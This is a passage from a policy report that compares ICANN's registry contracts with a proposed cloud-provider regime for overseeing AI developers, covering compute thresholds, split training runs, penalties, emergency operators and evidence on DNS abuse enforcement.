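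That speed can change the answer a lot. Heim and colleagues put the same threshold at around 60,000 H100s for 90 days, assuming the chips run at 34% of top speed. With the same assumption, Nvidia's published top speed for its fastest H100 gives about 38,000. The same chip-hours could also represent about twice as many calculations if an H100 uses 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones. A usable rule would have to set a standard speed for each chip and a method for counting less precise calculations.

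The provider can make a closer estimate by measuring how busy the chips were, but the result is still an upper limit for any one training run. A developer may use the same cluster to train several small models and answer users' questions, and without workload classification, all of that would look like one large run.

Biden's order required reporting of foreign customers' runs only if the cluster had a top speed of at least 10²⁰ calculations a second, the speed of about 100,000 H100s. The 20,000 chips in this example reach a fifth of that speed, so the run could have passed 10²⁶ calculations without having to be reported.

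### When two providers each see half

Suppose the developer rents 20,000 chips from one provider for about 72 days, then copies the half-trained model to a second provider and finishes training there. Each provider records about 35 million chip-hours, or 5 × 10²⁵ calculations, which is half the threshold. Unless the providers share records, neither has anything to report.

One remedy, which Heim and colleagues suggest, is for providers to watch for customers who reach a certain rate of computation, even if they leave before their total reaches the threshold. The 20,000 chips together perform 8 × 10¹⁸ useful calculations a second, which would pass the threshold in 145 days. Monitoring the rate would also catch customers who rent a large cluster for a short, harmless job, so a high rate would be better as a reason to ask questions than as proof of a breach.

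The more complete remedy is to combine the records. If competition law stops providers from sharing customer records with each other, they could still send them to the rule-setter. Registries already send ICANN monthly reports that identify each registrar by a standard number, so ICANN can add up a registrar's business across many domains, which no single registry could do. A cloud scheme would need a similar number for each large customer, linked to its ultimate owner. Otherwise, a developer could appear under a different subsidiary's name at each provider.

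Combining providers' records helps only if each provider can tell what its own machines were doing. Rahman and Tajdari point out that if customers can disguise training as something else, the defence against split runs also fails, because the rule-setter would be adding up the wrong jobs.

Heim and colleagues were not very worried that developers would avoid the threshold by splitting a model's computing among providers. They reasoned that each new generation of models needed roughly ten times as much computing power as the last. If the threshold were just above the current models, a developer would have to divide the next model among more than ten providers to keep each share below the threshold, and few providers have that much capacity. The argument works only if the most capable models use far more computing power than the threshold.

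### Most Claude models were below the threshold

Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ calculations to train. The next day, backslashN (2026) added in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, that according to Anthropic the figure included the later stages of training as well as the first.

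A perfectly enforced rule with a threshold of 10²⁶ would therefore have missed most of what Anthropic, one of the world's leading developers, released in 2026, and Anthropic would not have needed to split or disguise anything to avoid it.

backslashN thought this was very bad news for international agreements that depend on monitoring computing power. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that "most" leaves room for Anthropic's largest models to have gone over the threshold, and that what matters is how much computing power the dangerous abilities require. Nesov gave an example. If Claude Fable 5, one of Anthropic's strongest models, took 3 × 10²⁶ calculations, and newer methods cut the requirement to a third, a developer would still need 10²⁶ to match it. Those figures are guesses, and the next improvement in methods would put such a model below the line. The reply is better as an argument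 that the threshold still has some value than as a reason to leave it where it is.

The compute threshold could be lowered to cover smaller training runs. A run at 10²⁵ operations, the figure in the EU's AI Act, would take about 6.9 million chip-hours, or 145 days on 2,000 chips, and cost about $14 million. The provider would have to find these smaller runs among a much larger number of ordinary jobs, and false alarms would be more common.

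The European Commission can also designate a model based on its capabilities, regardless of its size. But Caputo expects the computing-power threshold to matter more in practice than this suggests, because officials with limited time need a cutoff to decide which models to examine. He also doubts that the law's wording, which refers to computing power used for training, fits models that get some of their ability from extra computation while answering a question.

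A rule-setter could instead try to measure ability directly. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers set limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text. In response, Kaplan points out that this measure leaves out reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which models learn tasks such as writing code and solving scientific problems. It would also be of little use to a cloud provider, which can't determine a model's loss from power use or billing records. The developer would have to report the loss, and the rule-setter would need some other way to check it.

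### Checking data and safety tests

A provider can't tell from chip-hours and power readings whether the training data included the genomes of dangerous viruses, or whether the developer ran the safety tests it had promised. The provider could find out by reading the developer's code and data, but Heim and colleagues consider that unacceptable.

They have more hope for confidential computing, which uses a sealed area inside a chip. The machine's owner can't read the programs that run there, and the chip can produce a signed statement about what ran. Nvidia's H100 has such an area. In principle, a developer could run an agreed safety test on its model there and send the rule-setter only the signed result. The rule-setter could then verify the score without seeing the model's weights. The statement would also need to contain a digital fingerprint of the model, so the developer couldn't test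 one model and release another.

According to Heim and colleagues, nobody had fully proved these techniques in everyday use as of 2024, and one method for verifying training data still involved showing sensitive material to the checker. Confidential computing can also hide information, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google sell it as a way for customers to keep their data private, even from the cloud provider. The technology helps a rule-setter only if the developer agrees or is obliged to produce the signed statements.

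The five draft conditions for AI developers would therefore be unequally easy to check.

| Draft condition | What the provider could check from its own records | What would need the developer's help |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Company documents and payments | Who really stands behind a named owner |
| Large training runs | Chip-hours and the probable type of work on its own machines | Computing done elsewhere, unless providers' records are combined |
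| Security of weights | Its own buildings and networks, and unusually large transfers out of the cluster | Access logs and who approved each copy |
| Published safety policy | Whether the policy exists | Whether the tests took place and what they found |
| Incident reports | Attacks on its own systems | Almost everything else |

### Constitutional limits in the United States

American courts might block a government order requiring providers to look inside customers' work. *Compute Monitoring* (Lu, 2025) sets out objections based on two parts of the US Constitution.

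The Fourth Amendment protects people from unreasonable searches by the government. It doesn't normally apply to a company that searches customers' files for its own reasons, and courts have accepted that internet companies scan for child sexual abuse material partly to protect their business. But a company that searches mainly to help the government can become the government's agent. Lu argues that a cloud provider would find it hard to claim a business reason for opening encrypted training data when it had never done so before and had promised customers that it wouldn't.

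The customer would also have to show a reasonable expectation of privacy. Lu compares encrypting data to locking a briefcase, which courts have treated as a sign that the owner expects privacy. The courts haven't settled the question for cloud computing. The legal scholar Orin Kerr argued in 2001 that encryption alone doesn't create a reasonable expectation of privacy.

The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people speak. Providers could invoke it against an order to write software that breaks their own encryption, because courts have sometimes treated code as speech. Apple made this argument in 2016, when the FBI wanted help unlocking an iPhone, but the FBI got into the phone another way and the court never ruled on it. Lu thinks an order to build a general way into customers' encrypted data would probably be unconstitutional. Some scholars reply that code that only performs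 a function isn't speech.

These objections are much weaker against coarse usage data. In 1979, the Supreme Court held that the Fourth Amendment didn't protect the numbers a person had dialled, because the telephone company recorded them for its own business. Chip-hours and payment details are similar. Courts also generally let the government require companies to disclose plain, uncontroversial facts if this isn't too burdensome. A report that a customer used 69 million chip-hours would probably qualify, but an opinion on whether the customer's model could help hackers might not. The Commerce Department's 2024 proposal came close to requiring such an opinion. Readings of power use and chip activity are probably less vulnerable to these objections too, at least where providers already collect them to maintain their machines.

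A scheme built on identity checks, chip-hours and the probable type of work could therefore avoid most of the constitutional problems. Lu accepts that the drawback is that the information easiest to collect may not be the most useful for assessing risk. The Claude figures illustrate this, since chip-hours alone would have given a regulator little reason to single out some of the year's most capable models.

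Contracts may allow more extensive inspections. Verisign agreed to ICANN's audits when it signed the registry agreement for .web, and an AI developer could agree to inspections when it rents a cluster. Lu finds that courts disagree about whether people consent to a search by accepting an online service's terms, and that much depends on how clear the terms are. A negotiated contract that named the inspector, the records and the notice period, as Verisign's does, would be far better evidence of consent than online terms that most users don't read. A developer could still argue that it had no real choice if the government had required every provider to include the same clause.

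## Penalties, suspension and continuity of service

In December 2017 a company called Atgron was running .wed, a domain for wedding websites that had only 39 names in it. ICANN sent Atgron a breach notice on 7 December and put an emergency operator in charge of .wed the next day. Ending Atgron's contract then took almost 34 months.

Verisign's agreement for .web contains the same two procedures, a slow one for disputes about whether the registry has kept its promises and a fast one for serious technical failure. A cloud scheme would probably need both, but it is harder to say what should trigger the fast one when the service is an AI model.

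### The slow way to end a contract

To terminate Verisign's agreement, ICANN must first tell the company in detail what it has done wrong and give it 30 days to put it right. If they still disagree, they must try mediation, which can last up to 90 days. Binding arbitration in Los Angeles follows, normally before one arbitrator and with a hearing of no more than a day. If the arbitrator rules against Verisign, it usually has another 10 days to comply before ICANN may terminate.

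These fixed periods add up to 130 days if they run one after another, but the agreement sets no deadline for the arbitrator's decision. In the .wed case, the arbitrator ruled on 16 September 2020, more than two and a half years after the breach notice, and ICANN terminated the contract on 5 October (ICANN, 2020).

ICANN's burden of proof depends on which promise the registry broke. For most operating duties, ICANN must show that the breach was "fundamental and material", but any unpaid fee is enough. Atgron lost because it hadn't paid its fees, which is much easier to prove than a failure to act promptly on phishing.

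ICANN can skip arbitration when an outside event has largely settled the facts. For example, it may terminate the agreement if Verisign files for bankruptcy, or if Verisign knowingly keeps an officer for more than 30 days after a court convicts that person of a felony. The agreement normally renews every ten years, but Verisign loses its right to renewal if arbitrators or courts find it in serious breach three times in one term, even if it fixed the problem each time.

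The slow procedure protects a company whose whole business may depend on one contract, but it would work poorly for AI training. A 145-day training run, for example, would be almost over by the time the procedure's fixed periods alone had passed. A cloud scheme would need a way to pause a disputed run while the arbitrator considered the case.

### Four hours of downtime

The fast procedure starts when a critical function has been down for too long in one week. The limit is four hours each for the name service and the digital signatures that show its answers are genuine, and 24 hours each for the registration interface and the public lookup service. Repeated failure to deposit usable data with the escrow agent also triggers the procedure. Once .web reaches any of these limits, ICANN may install an emergency operator without proving that Verisign was at fault.

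This works because ICANN and Verisign have already agreed how to measure downtime. If the agreement instead let ICANN step in when service was "seriously inadequate", Verisign could dispute whether it was, and an arbitrator would have to decide while .web names weren't working. Verisign could still dispute some outages, because those caused by extraordinary events beyond its control don't count as downtime.

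A registry can also trigger emergency operation on purpose. Atgron's contract with the company that ran its technical systems was about to expire. According to Domain Incite, Atgron switched off its public lookup service for a week in the hope of keeping its customers' names working. The outage exceeded the limit, and ICANN (2017) announced the emergency operator on 8 December.

Nominet, the British company that runs .uk, took over. ICANN signs up such operators in advance, and Domain Incite's *CIRA replaces CORE as emergency backup registry* named Nominet, China's CNNIC and Canada's CIRA as the three under contract at the time. An emergency operator needs three things to do the job:

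- *The data.* The escrow agent must release its deposits within 24 hours once ICANN invokes the emergency procedure. If the registry stops paying the agent, the agent must tell ICANN, which can pay the bill and recover the money later.
- *The money.* Verisign must maintain a bank guarantee or cash deposit for .web's first six years. If the agreement ends within five years, the fund must cover three years of critical functions. In the sixth year it need cover only one.
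- *The root entry.* ICANN can change the entry for .web so that lookup servers go to the emergency operator's machines.

The takeover wouldn't end Verisign's contract. Verisign could resume running .web by showing that the failure wouldn't recur and paying the reasonable costs of ICANN and the emergency operator. ICANN can therefore restore service before arguing about who was at fault.

The emergency operator is supposed to be temporary, but .wed stayed with Nominet for years, with its names essentially frozen. ICANN's *Next Steps for the .WED Generic Top-Level Domain* (2021) set out a plan to look for a qualified successor. Domain Incite reported in 2024 that a planned auction had not yet produced one. By then .desi and .nowruz had also needed emergency operators, .nowruz after its technical supplier ended their contract and began turning off services.

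### What a breach can cost

Damages under the .web agreement are surprisingly small, because the cap depends on what the registry has paid ICANN. A registry pays a fixed fee of $6,250 a quarter plus $0.25 for each transaction, meaning each year of a new or renewed registration. The transaction fee applies only above a threshold of 50,000 transactions, counted over a quarter or four quarters in a row. For a registry with one million transactions a year, spread evenly, the sum is:

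- fixed fees: 4 × $6,250 = $25,000
- transaction fees: 1,000,000 × $0.25 = $250,000
- total: $275,000

Ordinary damages can't exceed the fees that the registry paid over the previous 12 months, so $275,000 is also the most that ICANN could win from this registry. If the registry charges registrars $10 for each year of registration, the cap is less than 3% of its $10 million in sales. A new registry that has paid little in fees risks even less. The cap doesn't apply to the registry's duty to cover ICANN's losses from third parties' claims. ICANN's own liability for breaking the agreement has the same limit.

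The more serious penalties don't depend on this formula. Either party can ask for specific performance, an order to do what the contract requires. Such an order is more useful than money when, for instance, a registry has stopped depositing its data. If arbitrators find that a registry has repeatedly and wilfully broken its main duties, ICANN can ask them for punitive damages or operational sanctions, such as a temporary ban on selling new names.

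A ban on new registrations can cost a registry far more than the damages cap, while existing registrants can keep using and renewing their names. If a quarter of the registry's million annual transactions are new registrations, a three-month ban would stop about 62,500 of them, worth $625,000 at $10 each.

For AI, the nearest equivalent is a pause on new training while the developer's existing models keep running. At $2 per chip-hour, a 30-day pause on a cluster of 20,000 chips would waste $28.8 million in rent if the developer still had to pay. Developers save copies of a model during training, so they could usually resume without starting again. A cap on penalties based on ICANN's fees would be trivial by comparison. The EU's AI Act instead allows fines on developers of general-purpose models of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

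### How often ICANN has terminated contracts

ICANN has rarely ended a working registry's contract. Its public list of terminations, *Página de informações sobre a rescisão de contratos de registro*, has entries up to February 2026 and includes 20 terminations that ICANN began. Eleven of these, all in 2016, involved companies that hadn't completed the steps needed to put their domains into service. The other nine include .wed and five domains run by Asia Green IT System, whose contracts for all five ended on 21 December 2024. More than 1,200 new domains entered the root after the 2012 application round, so these nine are under 1% of the total.

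Registries themselves ended more than 130 agreements over the same period. Most covered brand domains that their owners no longer wanted, such as .mcdonalds, .intel and .volkswagen. ICANN usually removed these from the root without looking for a new operator, since removing them would affect few people outside the company.

The small number of forced terminations could mean that registries fix problems when ICANN threatens them, or that ICANN is reluctant to use such a drastic penalty. The totals alone don't show which is true.

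ICANN has been more willing to remove registrars, and has terminated dozens since it began accrediting them. One of the largest was RegisterFly, an American registrar that was failing to renew names its customers had paid for. ICANN ended its accreditation in March 2007, but customers still needed someone to take over their records. The accreditation agreement already provided for registrars to deposit data in escrow, but ICANN had never started the programme. It had to go to court to get the data, and about 850,000 names moved to another registrar, GoDaddy, that May. ICANN started the escrow programme later that year.

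### When cloud providers cut off a customer

Cloud providers can act much faster than ICANN, and they normally decide for themselves whether a customer has broken the rules. On 9 January 2021, three days after the attack on the US Capitol, Amazon told the social network Parler that it would suspend its account the following night. Amazon said that it had reported 98 posts encouraging violence over several weeks and that Parler couldn't moderate such material effectively.

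Parler sued, arguing among other things that its contract gave it 30 days to fix a breach, the same period Verisign gets. On 21 January a federal judge refused to order Amazon to restore the service, noting that the contract also allowed immediate suspension or termination in some circumstances. Parler was offline for about five weeks and returned in February with a smaller hosting company.

Microsoft's action against an Israeli military unit was more selective. In August 2025 the Guardian and two partner publications reported that Unit 8200, an intelligence unit, was using Microsoft's cloud to store recordings of Palestinians' phone calls. Microsoft ordered a review and on 25 September said it had disabled some storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry, because Microsoft's terms ban mass surveillance of civilians. It kept providing the ministry with other services.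 The Guardian reported that the unit had already moved the data out and planned to put it in Amazon's cloud.

Microsoft said it had relied on its own business records, including records of storage use in the Netherlands, without reading the customer's content. An earlier review, which Microsoft described in May, had found no evidence that its technology had been used to harm people in Gaza. Journalists with sources inside the organisations had to show Microsoft where to look, so a provider's own monitoring may not be enough to justify a penalty even when the relevant records exist.

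A provider can also cut off too much. In July 2025 Microsoft blocked Nayara Energy, which runs a major oil refinery in India, from its e-mail and other services after the European Union imposed sanctions on the company, which is partly owned by Russia's Rosneft. Indian law didn't require Nayara to follow those sanctions. Nayara went to the Delhi High Court, and Microsoft restored access about a week after the cut-off.

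No cloud provider appears to have cut off a leading AI developer in this way. Parler had to go to court after it had lost its servers, whereas ICANN normally needs an arbitrator's ruling before it can terminate Verisign's contract.

Laketić (2025), in *Internet Infrastructure and Content Moderation in the Shadows*, argues that ICANN should focus on keeping the domain name system stable and not judge content. Laketić warns that if ICANN did judge content, governments could use the system to silence dissidents and minorities. A cloud scheme can't avoid such judgments altogether, so the warning is a better reason to give them to an independent body than to exclude them.

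### Who suffers when a model loses its servers

When a registry's contract ends, registrants who did nothing wrong can lose their websites and e-mail. An AI developer's customers would be in the same position if a cloud provider cut the developer off. A travel company whose chatbot ran on the developer's model, for example, would have to find another model, test it and rewrite instructions that no longer worked. The travel company might manage with a basic replacement for a week, but a company that used the model to sort urgent messages from patients might not.

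The coding tool Windsurf had a limited version of this problem in June 2025, when Anthropic withdrew most of Windsurf's direct access to Claude models. Windsurf's chief executive said the company had less than five days' notice. Because Anthropic also sold Claude through other clouds, Windsurf could look for capacity there, and it restricted some users' access in the meantime. If Anthropic had lost all its servers, no other supplier could have provided the models.

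Providers can reduce the damage by suspending only the workload that caused the breach. An unreported training run justifies stopping the training but not shutting down a chatbot the developer has already released. If the deployed model is itself dangerous, however, the provider may have to stop serving it, even though this will harm customers who did nothing wrong.

### Escrow and an emergency operator for AI

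An escrow agent could store a model with a trillion weights on a single hard drive, since at two bytes per weight it takes up about two terabytes. But a working service also needs the software that runs the model, the filters that block harmful requests, and staff who know how to operate both.

Security is a more serious problem. Verisign's deposits are mostly records about domain names, whereas a frontier model's weights may be a developer's most valuable asset and dangerous if stolen. Every extra copy gives thieves another target. The developer could encrypt the deposit and divide the key, so that neither the escrow agent nor the rule-setter could open it alone. This would make theft harder but would also slow an emergency release.

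The emergency operator would then need chips. Running 5,000 chips for 90 days would cost $21.6 million at $2 per chip-hour, before staff and other costs. A developer could provide a bank guarantee for this amount, much as Verisign does for .web, but the money might not secure chips during a shortage. Another cloud provider that already hosted the model would be a more realistic emergency operator, since it would have both the weights and the chips.

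These arrangements make sense if a developer goes bankrupt, a provider fails, or the two have a billing dispute, but much less sense if the rule-setter has stopped the model because it is dangerous. ICANN can move a bad registry's domain names to another operator because a name like example.web is no more harmful when Nominet runs .web than when Verisign does. But a model that helps people make biological weapons is just as dangerous on a different company's servers.

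An emergency operator for AI should therefore handle only failures unrelated to the model's safety. It could keep the existing version running for a fixed period, perhaps 90 days, without adding new customers or features. That would resemble the freeze on .wed, but with a firm end date. Someone would still have to watch for misuse and fix security flaws, since an unsupervised model might become less safe even if its weights never changed.

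### A ladder of penalties

A cloud scheme could combine ICANN's procedures with the more selective suspensions that cloud providers can carry out, for example through the following escalating steps.

| Step | Example of a breach | Effect on the developer | Who should decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | An ownership record is out of date | It has seven days to correct the record | Cloud provider |
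| Formal breach notice | It reported a large training run late | It has 30 days to correct the problem and may face an audit | Rule-setter |
| Financial penalty | It repeatedly fails to report | It pays an amount linked to its spending on computing | Arbitrator or court |
| Pause on new training | It refuses an agreed inspection | It can't start or continue large runs, but existing services stay up | Rule-setter, with an arbitrator's review within days |
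| Emergency suspension | Its cluster is attacking other computers | The provider stops the affected workload at once | Cloud provider, with the rule-setter's review within 72 hours |
| Full cut-off | It wilfully breaks major conditions again and again | All participating providers stop serving it, with a period for safe services to wind down | Arbitrator or court |

In an emergency, a provider could suspend a developer without going through the earlier steps. If someone is copying stolen weights out of a data centre, the provider has to act within minutes, so a warning would be useless. But the provider should have to show the rule-setter its evidence soon afterwards and restore service if the suspension was a mistake. Without that review, providers would have the power over developers that Amazon had over Parler, and some providers compete with the developers they would be suspending.

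The emergency step needs triggers as clear as four hours of downtime. Attack traffic from a cluster or a customer's appearance on a sanctions list might qualify. A warning from workload-classification software alone shouldn't, because the software raises false alarms. Some of the most serious risks, such as a developer losing control of a model, are hard to capture in a single measurement, so the rule-setter would also need experts on call to assess them quickly.

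Every participating provider has to enforce a full cut-off, or the developer can move to one that doesn't. ICANN can cut off a registry by changing one entry in the root zone, but a cloud rule-setter would have to notify many companies and check that they complied. The rule-setter would need fines or court orders against developers that use their own chips.

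## Did ICANN's conditions reduce abuse of domain names?

Since 2013, ICANN's contracts have passed a ban on phishing and malware down to registrants, and since April 2024 they have also required registries and registrars to act when registrants break it. DNS abuse is therefore the best available test of whether contract terms can change the conduct of people who have no contract with the organization that sets them. The results so far are disappointing because, although registrars usually act when ICANN presses them about a particular name, criminals have been buying more names.

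### From a ban to a duty to act

The 2013 terms already included the flow-down clause, periodic checks and abuse statistics that are now in the .web agreement. Registrars had to investigate reports of abuse and respond appropriately. Critics found these terms weak because they did not clearly require anyone to take a phishing site offline. A registry could count 500 phishing sites, record the number and do nothing more, and a registrar could forward a complaint to the customer and call that an appropriate response.

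A team from the Generic Names Supporting Organization (GNSO), which develops ICANN's policy for domains other than country codes, looked for gaps of this kind in 2021 and 2022. Later changes to the contracts closed some of them, according to an ICANN issue report (2025). The chair of the registrars' group supported the changes in October 2023, writing in CircleID's *Mitigating DNS Abuse and Safeguarding the Internet* (2023) that they would make it "crystal clear that action must be taken" on reports backed by good evidence.

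The amendments took effect on 5 April 2024. A registrar with actionable evidence of DNS abuse must now "promptly take the appropriate mitigation action(s)" to stop or disrupt it, and registries have the similar duty that appears in Verisign's agreement for .web. The duty covers five harms:

- phishing, in which a fake site or message tricks people into giving away passwords or money;
- malware, or harmful software;
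- botnets, which are networks of hijacked computers;
- pharming, which secretly redirects people to fake sites;
- spam, but only when it delivers one of the other four.

The amendments set no deadline in hours. They also apply only once a registry or registrar has evidence of abuse, so they don't require anyone to stop criminals from buying names.

### ICANN's enforcement since 2024

In the first six months, ICANN opened 192 investigations and sent formal breach notices to one registry and one registrar. The 154 cases it resolved led to more than 2,700 names being suspended and more than 350 phishing sites being disabled. By 5 December 2025 it had opened 463 investigations and issued four breach notices, according to its staff briefing *Contractual Compliance Update* (2026). It issued a fifth notice in January over a failure to investigate reports about nearly 20,000 names allegedly linked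 to investment and cryptocurrency fraud. The contracts' definition of DNS abuse doesn't cover that kind of fraud, so ICANN had to rely on the duty to investigate reports.

According to *ICANN Reports Two Years of DNS Abuse Enforcement* (2026), the registrar NiceNIC's summary of an ICANN announcement, ICANN opened nearly 530 investigations and resolved more than 480 in the two years to 5 April 2026. In about 66% of them, a registry or registrar stopped the abuse. In another 8%, it only disrupted the abuse, often because the name belonged to an innocent person whose site criminals had hacked. The investigations covered more than 25,000 domain names. ICANN opened about 32 investigations a month in the first six months and about 19 a month after that.

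ICANN receives far more complaints than it investigates. From July 2025 to June 2026, it received 15,952 complaints about how registrars had handled abuse of all kinds, and it closed 14,018 (ICANN, 2026). It had sent 475 of the closed complaints, or about 3%, to a registrar, and it closed the rest as invalid. ICANN closed 6,045 complaints in May 2026 alone. Excluding that month, it sent about 5% to registrars.

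An invalid complaint may still describe real abuse. ICANN (2026) gives separate figures, for the year to May 2026, on why it closed phishing complaints without contacting the registrar. In about 45% of them, the domain name was already inactive. In another 41%, there was no evidence that the complainant had first reported the abuse to the registrar or registry. Many of the rest concerned country-code domains, which ICANN's contracts don't cover.

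Registrars suspended the domain name in 136 of the 202 phishing cases that ICANN resolved with them that year. In another 44, ICANN accepted that the registrar didn't have actionable evidence. Over the same period, ICANN sent one breach notice under the DNS-abuse terms, in July 2025, and no suspension or termination notices.

The number of complaints is a poor guide to the amount of abuse. Phishing complaints rose from 1,189 in March 2026 to 3,988 in April, then fell to 658 in May, and phishing itself is unlikely to have changed that much. ICANN's *Contractual Compliance Twelve-Month Trends on DNS Abuse Reporting* explains that the count includes every complaint in which someone ticked a box for DNS abuse, with or without evidence.

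ICANN also audits registries. Its latest audit took a year and covered 21 top-level domains, including their compliance with the new duties, according to CADE's *ICANN releases January 2026 audit report on gTLD registry compliance* (2026). But audits and complaints reach only part of the market. In 2024, ICANN's board warned against judging the amendments by compliance figures alone, because compliance staff see only the abuse in their own cases. GAC's *DNS Abuse Mitigation*, a briefing for ICANN's committee of governments, reproduces the board's comments.

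### What the other studies measure

Rose and Aaron (2026) sent ICANN's board a study by their firm, Interisle Consulting Group, of how many new domain names end up on security blocklists (*Submission of Interisle research report*). The NetBeacon Institute regularly counts phishing and malware, and the DNS Research Federation tracks how quickly registries and registrars disable reported names. *INFERMAL* (Nosyk, Korczyński and colleagues, 2025) examined what attracts criminals to particular registrars and domains.

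| Study | Source data | What counts as abuse | Who paid for it or runs it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rose and Aaron | Eight blocklist providers, plus lists of names from police, court cases and security firms | Any listing, including names with no stated type of abuse | Sponsors include Meta, Spamhaus, SURBL and the Coalition for Online Accountability |
| NetBeacon Institute | Four lists of phishing and malware | Phishing and malware | Public Interest Registry, which runs .org |
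| DNS Research Federation | Abuse reports, with repeated checks on whether the name still works | Phishing and malware | The federation, a research group |
| Nosyk and colleagues | More than 29,000 names, half of them legitimate | Phishing | ICANN |

Some of these sponsors have an interest in the result. Spamhaus and SURBL sell blocklists and supplied data to Interisle, so they benefit if the problem looks large. Public Interest Registry has to follow ICANN's abuse rules, so it has a stake in how narrowly people define abuse. Rose and Aaron say their sponsors didn't influence the findings. KOR Labs, a research company linked to Grenoble Alpes University, does the technical work for NetBeacon and carried out INFERMAL.

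### One new name in ten

Companies that run e-mail services, browsers and networks use blocklists to protect their users from dangerous sites. Rose and Aaron found that people registered 84,961,989 domain names in 2025, not counting those under country codes, and that 8,496,811 of them, or 10%, were on a blocklist by 18 May 2026. About 98% of the listed names appeared to belong to criminals from the start, and the rest to people whose sites criminals had broken into.

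They think that the true share may be about 20%. Some criminals leave names unused for months so that they look less suspicious, and Rose and Aaron expect the listed total for 2025 to reach 10.1 million by the end of 2026. They then add two-thirds, because researchers at ICANN found that for every three listed names, criminals had probably registered another two in the same batches:

- 10.1 million × 5/3 ≈ 16.8 million
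- 16.8 million ÷ 85 million ≈ 20%

This estimate may count some names twice, because some of the unlisted neighbours could join a blocklist later in 2026. Applying the two-thirds ratio only to names already listed gives a total of about 14.2 million, or 17%. However, ICANN's researchers thought their ratio was probably too low, because they had left out batches of more than 1,000 names. The 10% figure is more reliable than either estimate because it is a count.

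ICANN's investigations dealt with about 25,000 domain names in two years, equal to 0.3% of the number of names from 2025 alone that reached a blocklist. Many of the blocklisted names fall outside ICANN's definition of abuse, but the gap is still very large. If the amendments have had a large effect, it must have come from registries and registrars acting without an ICANN investigation.

Interisle's case studies suggest that registrars and registries often didn't remove abusive names. The .loan domain grew from about 7,000 names in January 2024 to 132,258 in September 2025, and 76,892 of these were put on a blocklist. Registrars and the registry removed only about 7% of the listed names before they were a year old. In .pink, they had removed about 16% of the listed names by September 2025. Interisle also found more than 40,000 unlisted names in the two domains that closely matched the listed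 ones, all still working.

Most of the listed names in both domains appear to have come from FUNNULL, an organisation that supplies websites and hosting to criminals in Southeast Asia. After the US government imposed sanctions on it on 29 May 2025, FUNNULL registered thousands more .loan names, including large sets at American registrars. Since legal sanctions didn't stop those sales, a contractual duty that begins only after someone produces evidence was unlikely to.

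However, FUNNULL's names are an imperfect test of ICANN's terms, because many served fake investment sites and a registrar could argue that investment fraud isn't phishing. A smaller group of 442 .pink names is a better test, because criminals used them to steal logins for the messaging service Telegram, which is plainly phishing. Months later, only 34 were under suspension. Only 77 had appeared on Interisle's blocklists, so the registrar may never have received evidence about the others, even though all 442 names followed the same pattern of "teleg" and four random letters.

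### Why the counts differ by a factor of ten

For November 2025, NetBeacon counted 28,076 phishing domain names and Interisle counted 299,369. NetBeacon's lists are much shorter, with 375,311 names over the whole year compared with almost 14.9 million on Interisle's.

In CircleID's *What the Interisle Report Reveals, and What It Doesn’t, About DNS Abuse*, Christian Dawson, who heads a trade group for internet infrastructure companies, attributed the gap to different aims. NetBeacon follows ICANN's definition, whereas Interisle also includes suspected scams, names advertised in spam, and blocklisted names with no assigned type of abuse. The difference in definitions explains much of the gap between the yearly totals, but not the gap between the November figures, which both cover only phishing. For those figures, the choice of blocklists and the amount of proof each list requires must matter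 more. The NetBeacon Institute's *Why do different DNS Abuse measurement projects result in different numbers?* also cites the choice of source lists, along with how the data is cleaned.

Dawson's stronger objection is that a blocklist entry is not enough evidence to suspend a name. Blocklist operators can list a name because it resembles 500 others registered in the same hour, before it has done any harm. That is reasonable for an e-mail filter, because a mistake does little harm and the company can correct it. A wrongful suspension does much more damage, so a registrar needs proof about that particular name. On an ICANN mailing list, karl (2026) compared blocklist entries to hearsay but accepted that they could help identify names that deserve a closer look.

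ICANN's technology office has also cautioned against treating every listed name as confirmed DNS abuse. Andrew Campling, a consultant, summarised the office's argument in CircleID's *DNS Abuse and Criminal Infrastructure* and thought its point about definitions was valid. But he argued that any industry should be seriously concerned if criminals might control a material share of what it sells.

ICANN's own measurement system, Metrica, counts listed names that still work on a given day, so a name leaves the count once it is suspended. Interisle counts every name that joins a list, even if the registrar suspends it an hour later. If registrars suspended names faster, Metrica's figure would fall but Interisle's would not change.

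Faster suspensions could even raise Interisle's count of malicious registrations. Suppose a phisher needs 100 working names at all times. If each name lasts ten days, the phisher has to buy 3,650 a year. If registrars cut that to five days, the phisher has to buy 7,300. Malicious registrations would double because registrars acted faster, but the public would still face 100 phishing sites on any given day, and the phisher would lose only the price of the extra names.

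### Cheap names and other registrars

That price is often very low. In late 2025 the Japanese registrar GMO sold .bond names for about 75 cents each and registered more than a million of them, nearly all apparently generated by software. At that price, the phisher's extra 3,650 names would cost about $2,700.

ICANN's *Insights and Clarifications on the INFERMAL Study* (2025) describes INFERMAL as a study of attackers' preferences. The project compared phishing names with legitimate ones on 73 features, according to CADE's *ICANN’s new study examines attacker preferences in domain registration*. Nosyk and colleagues found that a price one dollar lower was associated with 49% more malicious registrations, and free extras such as web hosting with 88% more phishing names. The largest increase, 401%, was associated with an API that lets customers' software open accounts or register names automatically.

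These are statistical associations, so raising a registrar's prices by a dollar wouldn't necessarily cut its phishing by a third. A registrar that sells very cheap names may also employ fewer people to deal with abuse. But the findings fit Interisle's figures, which show big differences between companies with the same duties to ICANN. Less than 5% of the names registered in 2025 at GoDaddy, the largest registrar, reached a blocklist, compared with 87.6% at NiceNIC, the registrar that published the summary of ICANN's enforcement. The .xyz domain added 7.2 million names in 2025 and only about 4% of them were blocklisted, so fast growth doesn't have to bring a lot of abuse.

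ICANN's terms are the same for all registrars, so they can't explain these differences between them. Prices and sales practices probably explain more. Criminals can also switch registrars, so if ICANN forces one to check its customers properly, its figures may improve while criminals buy just as many names from a cheaper or less careful one.

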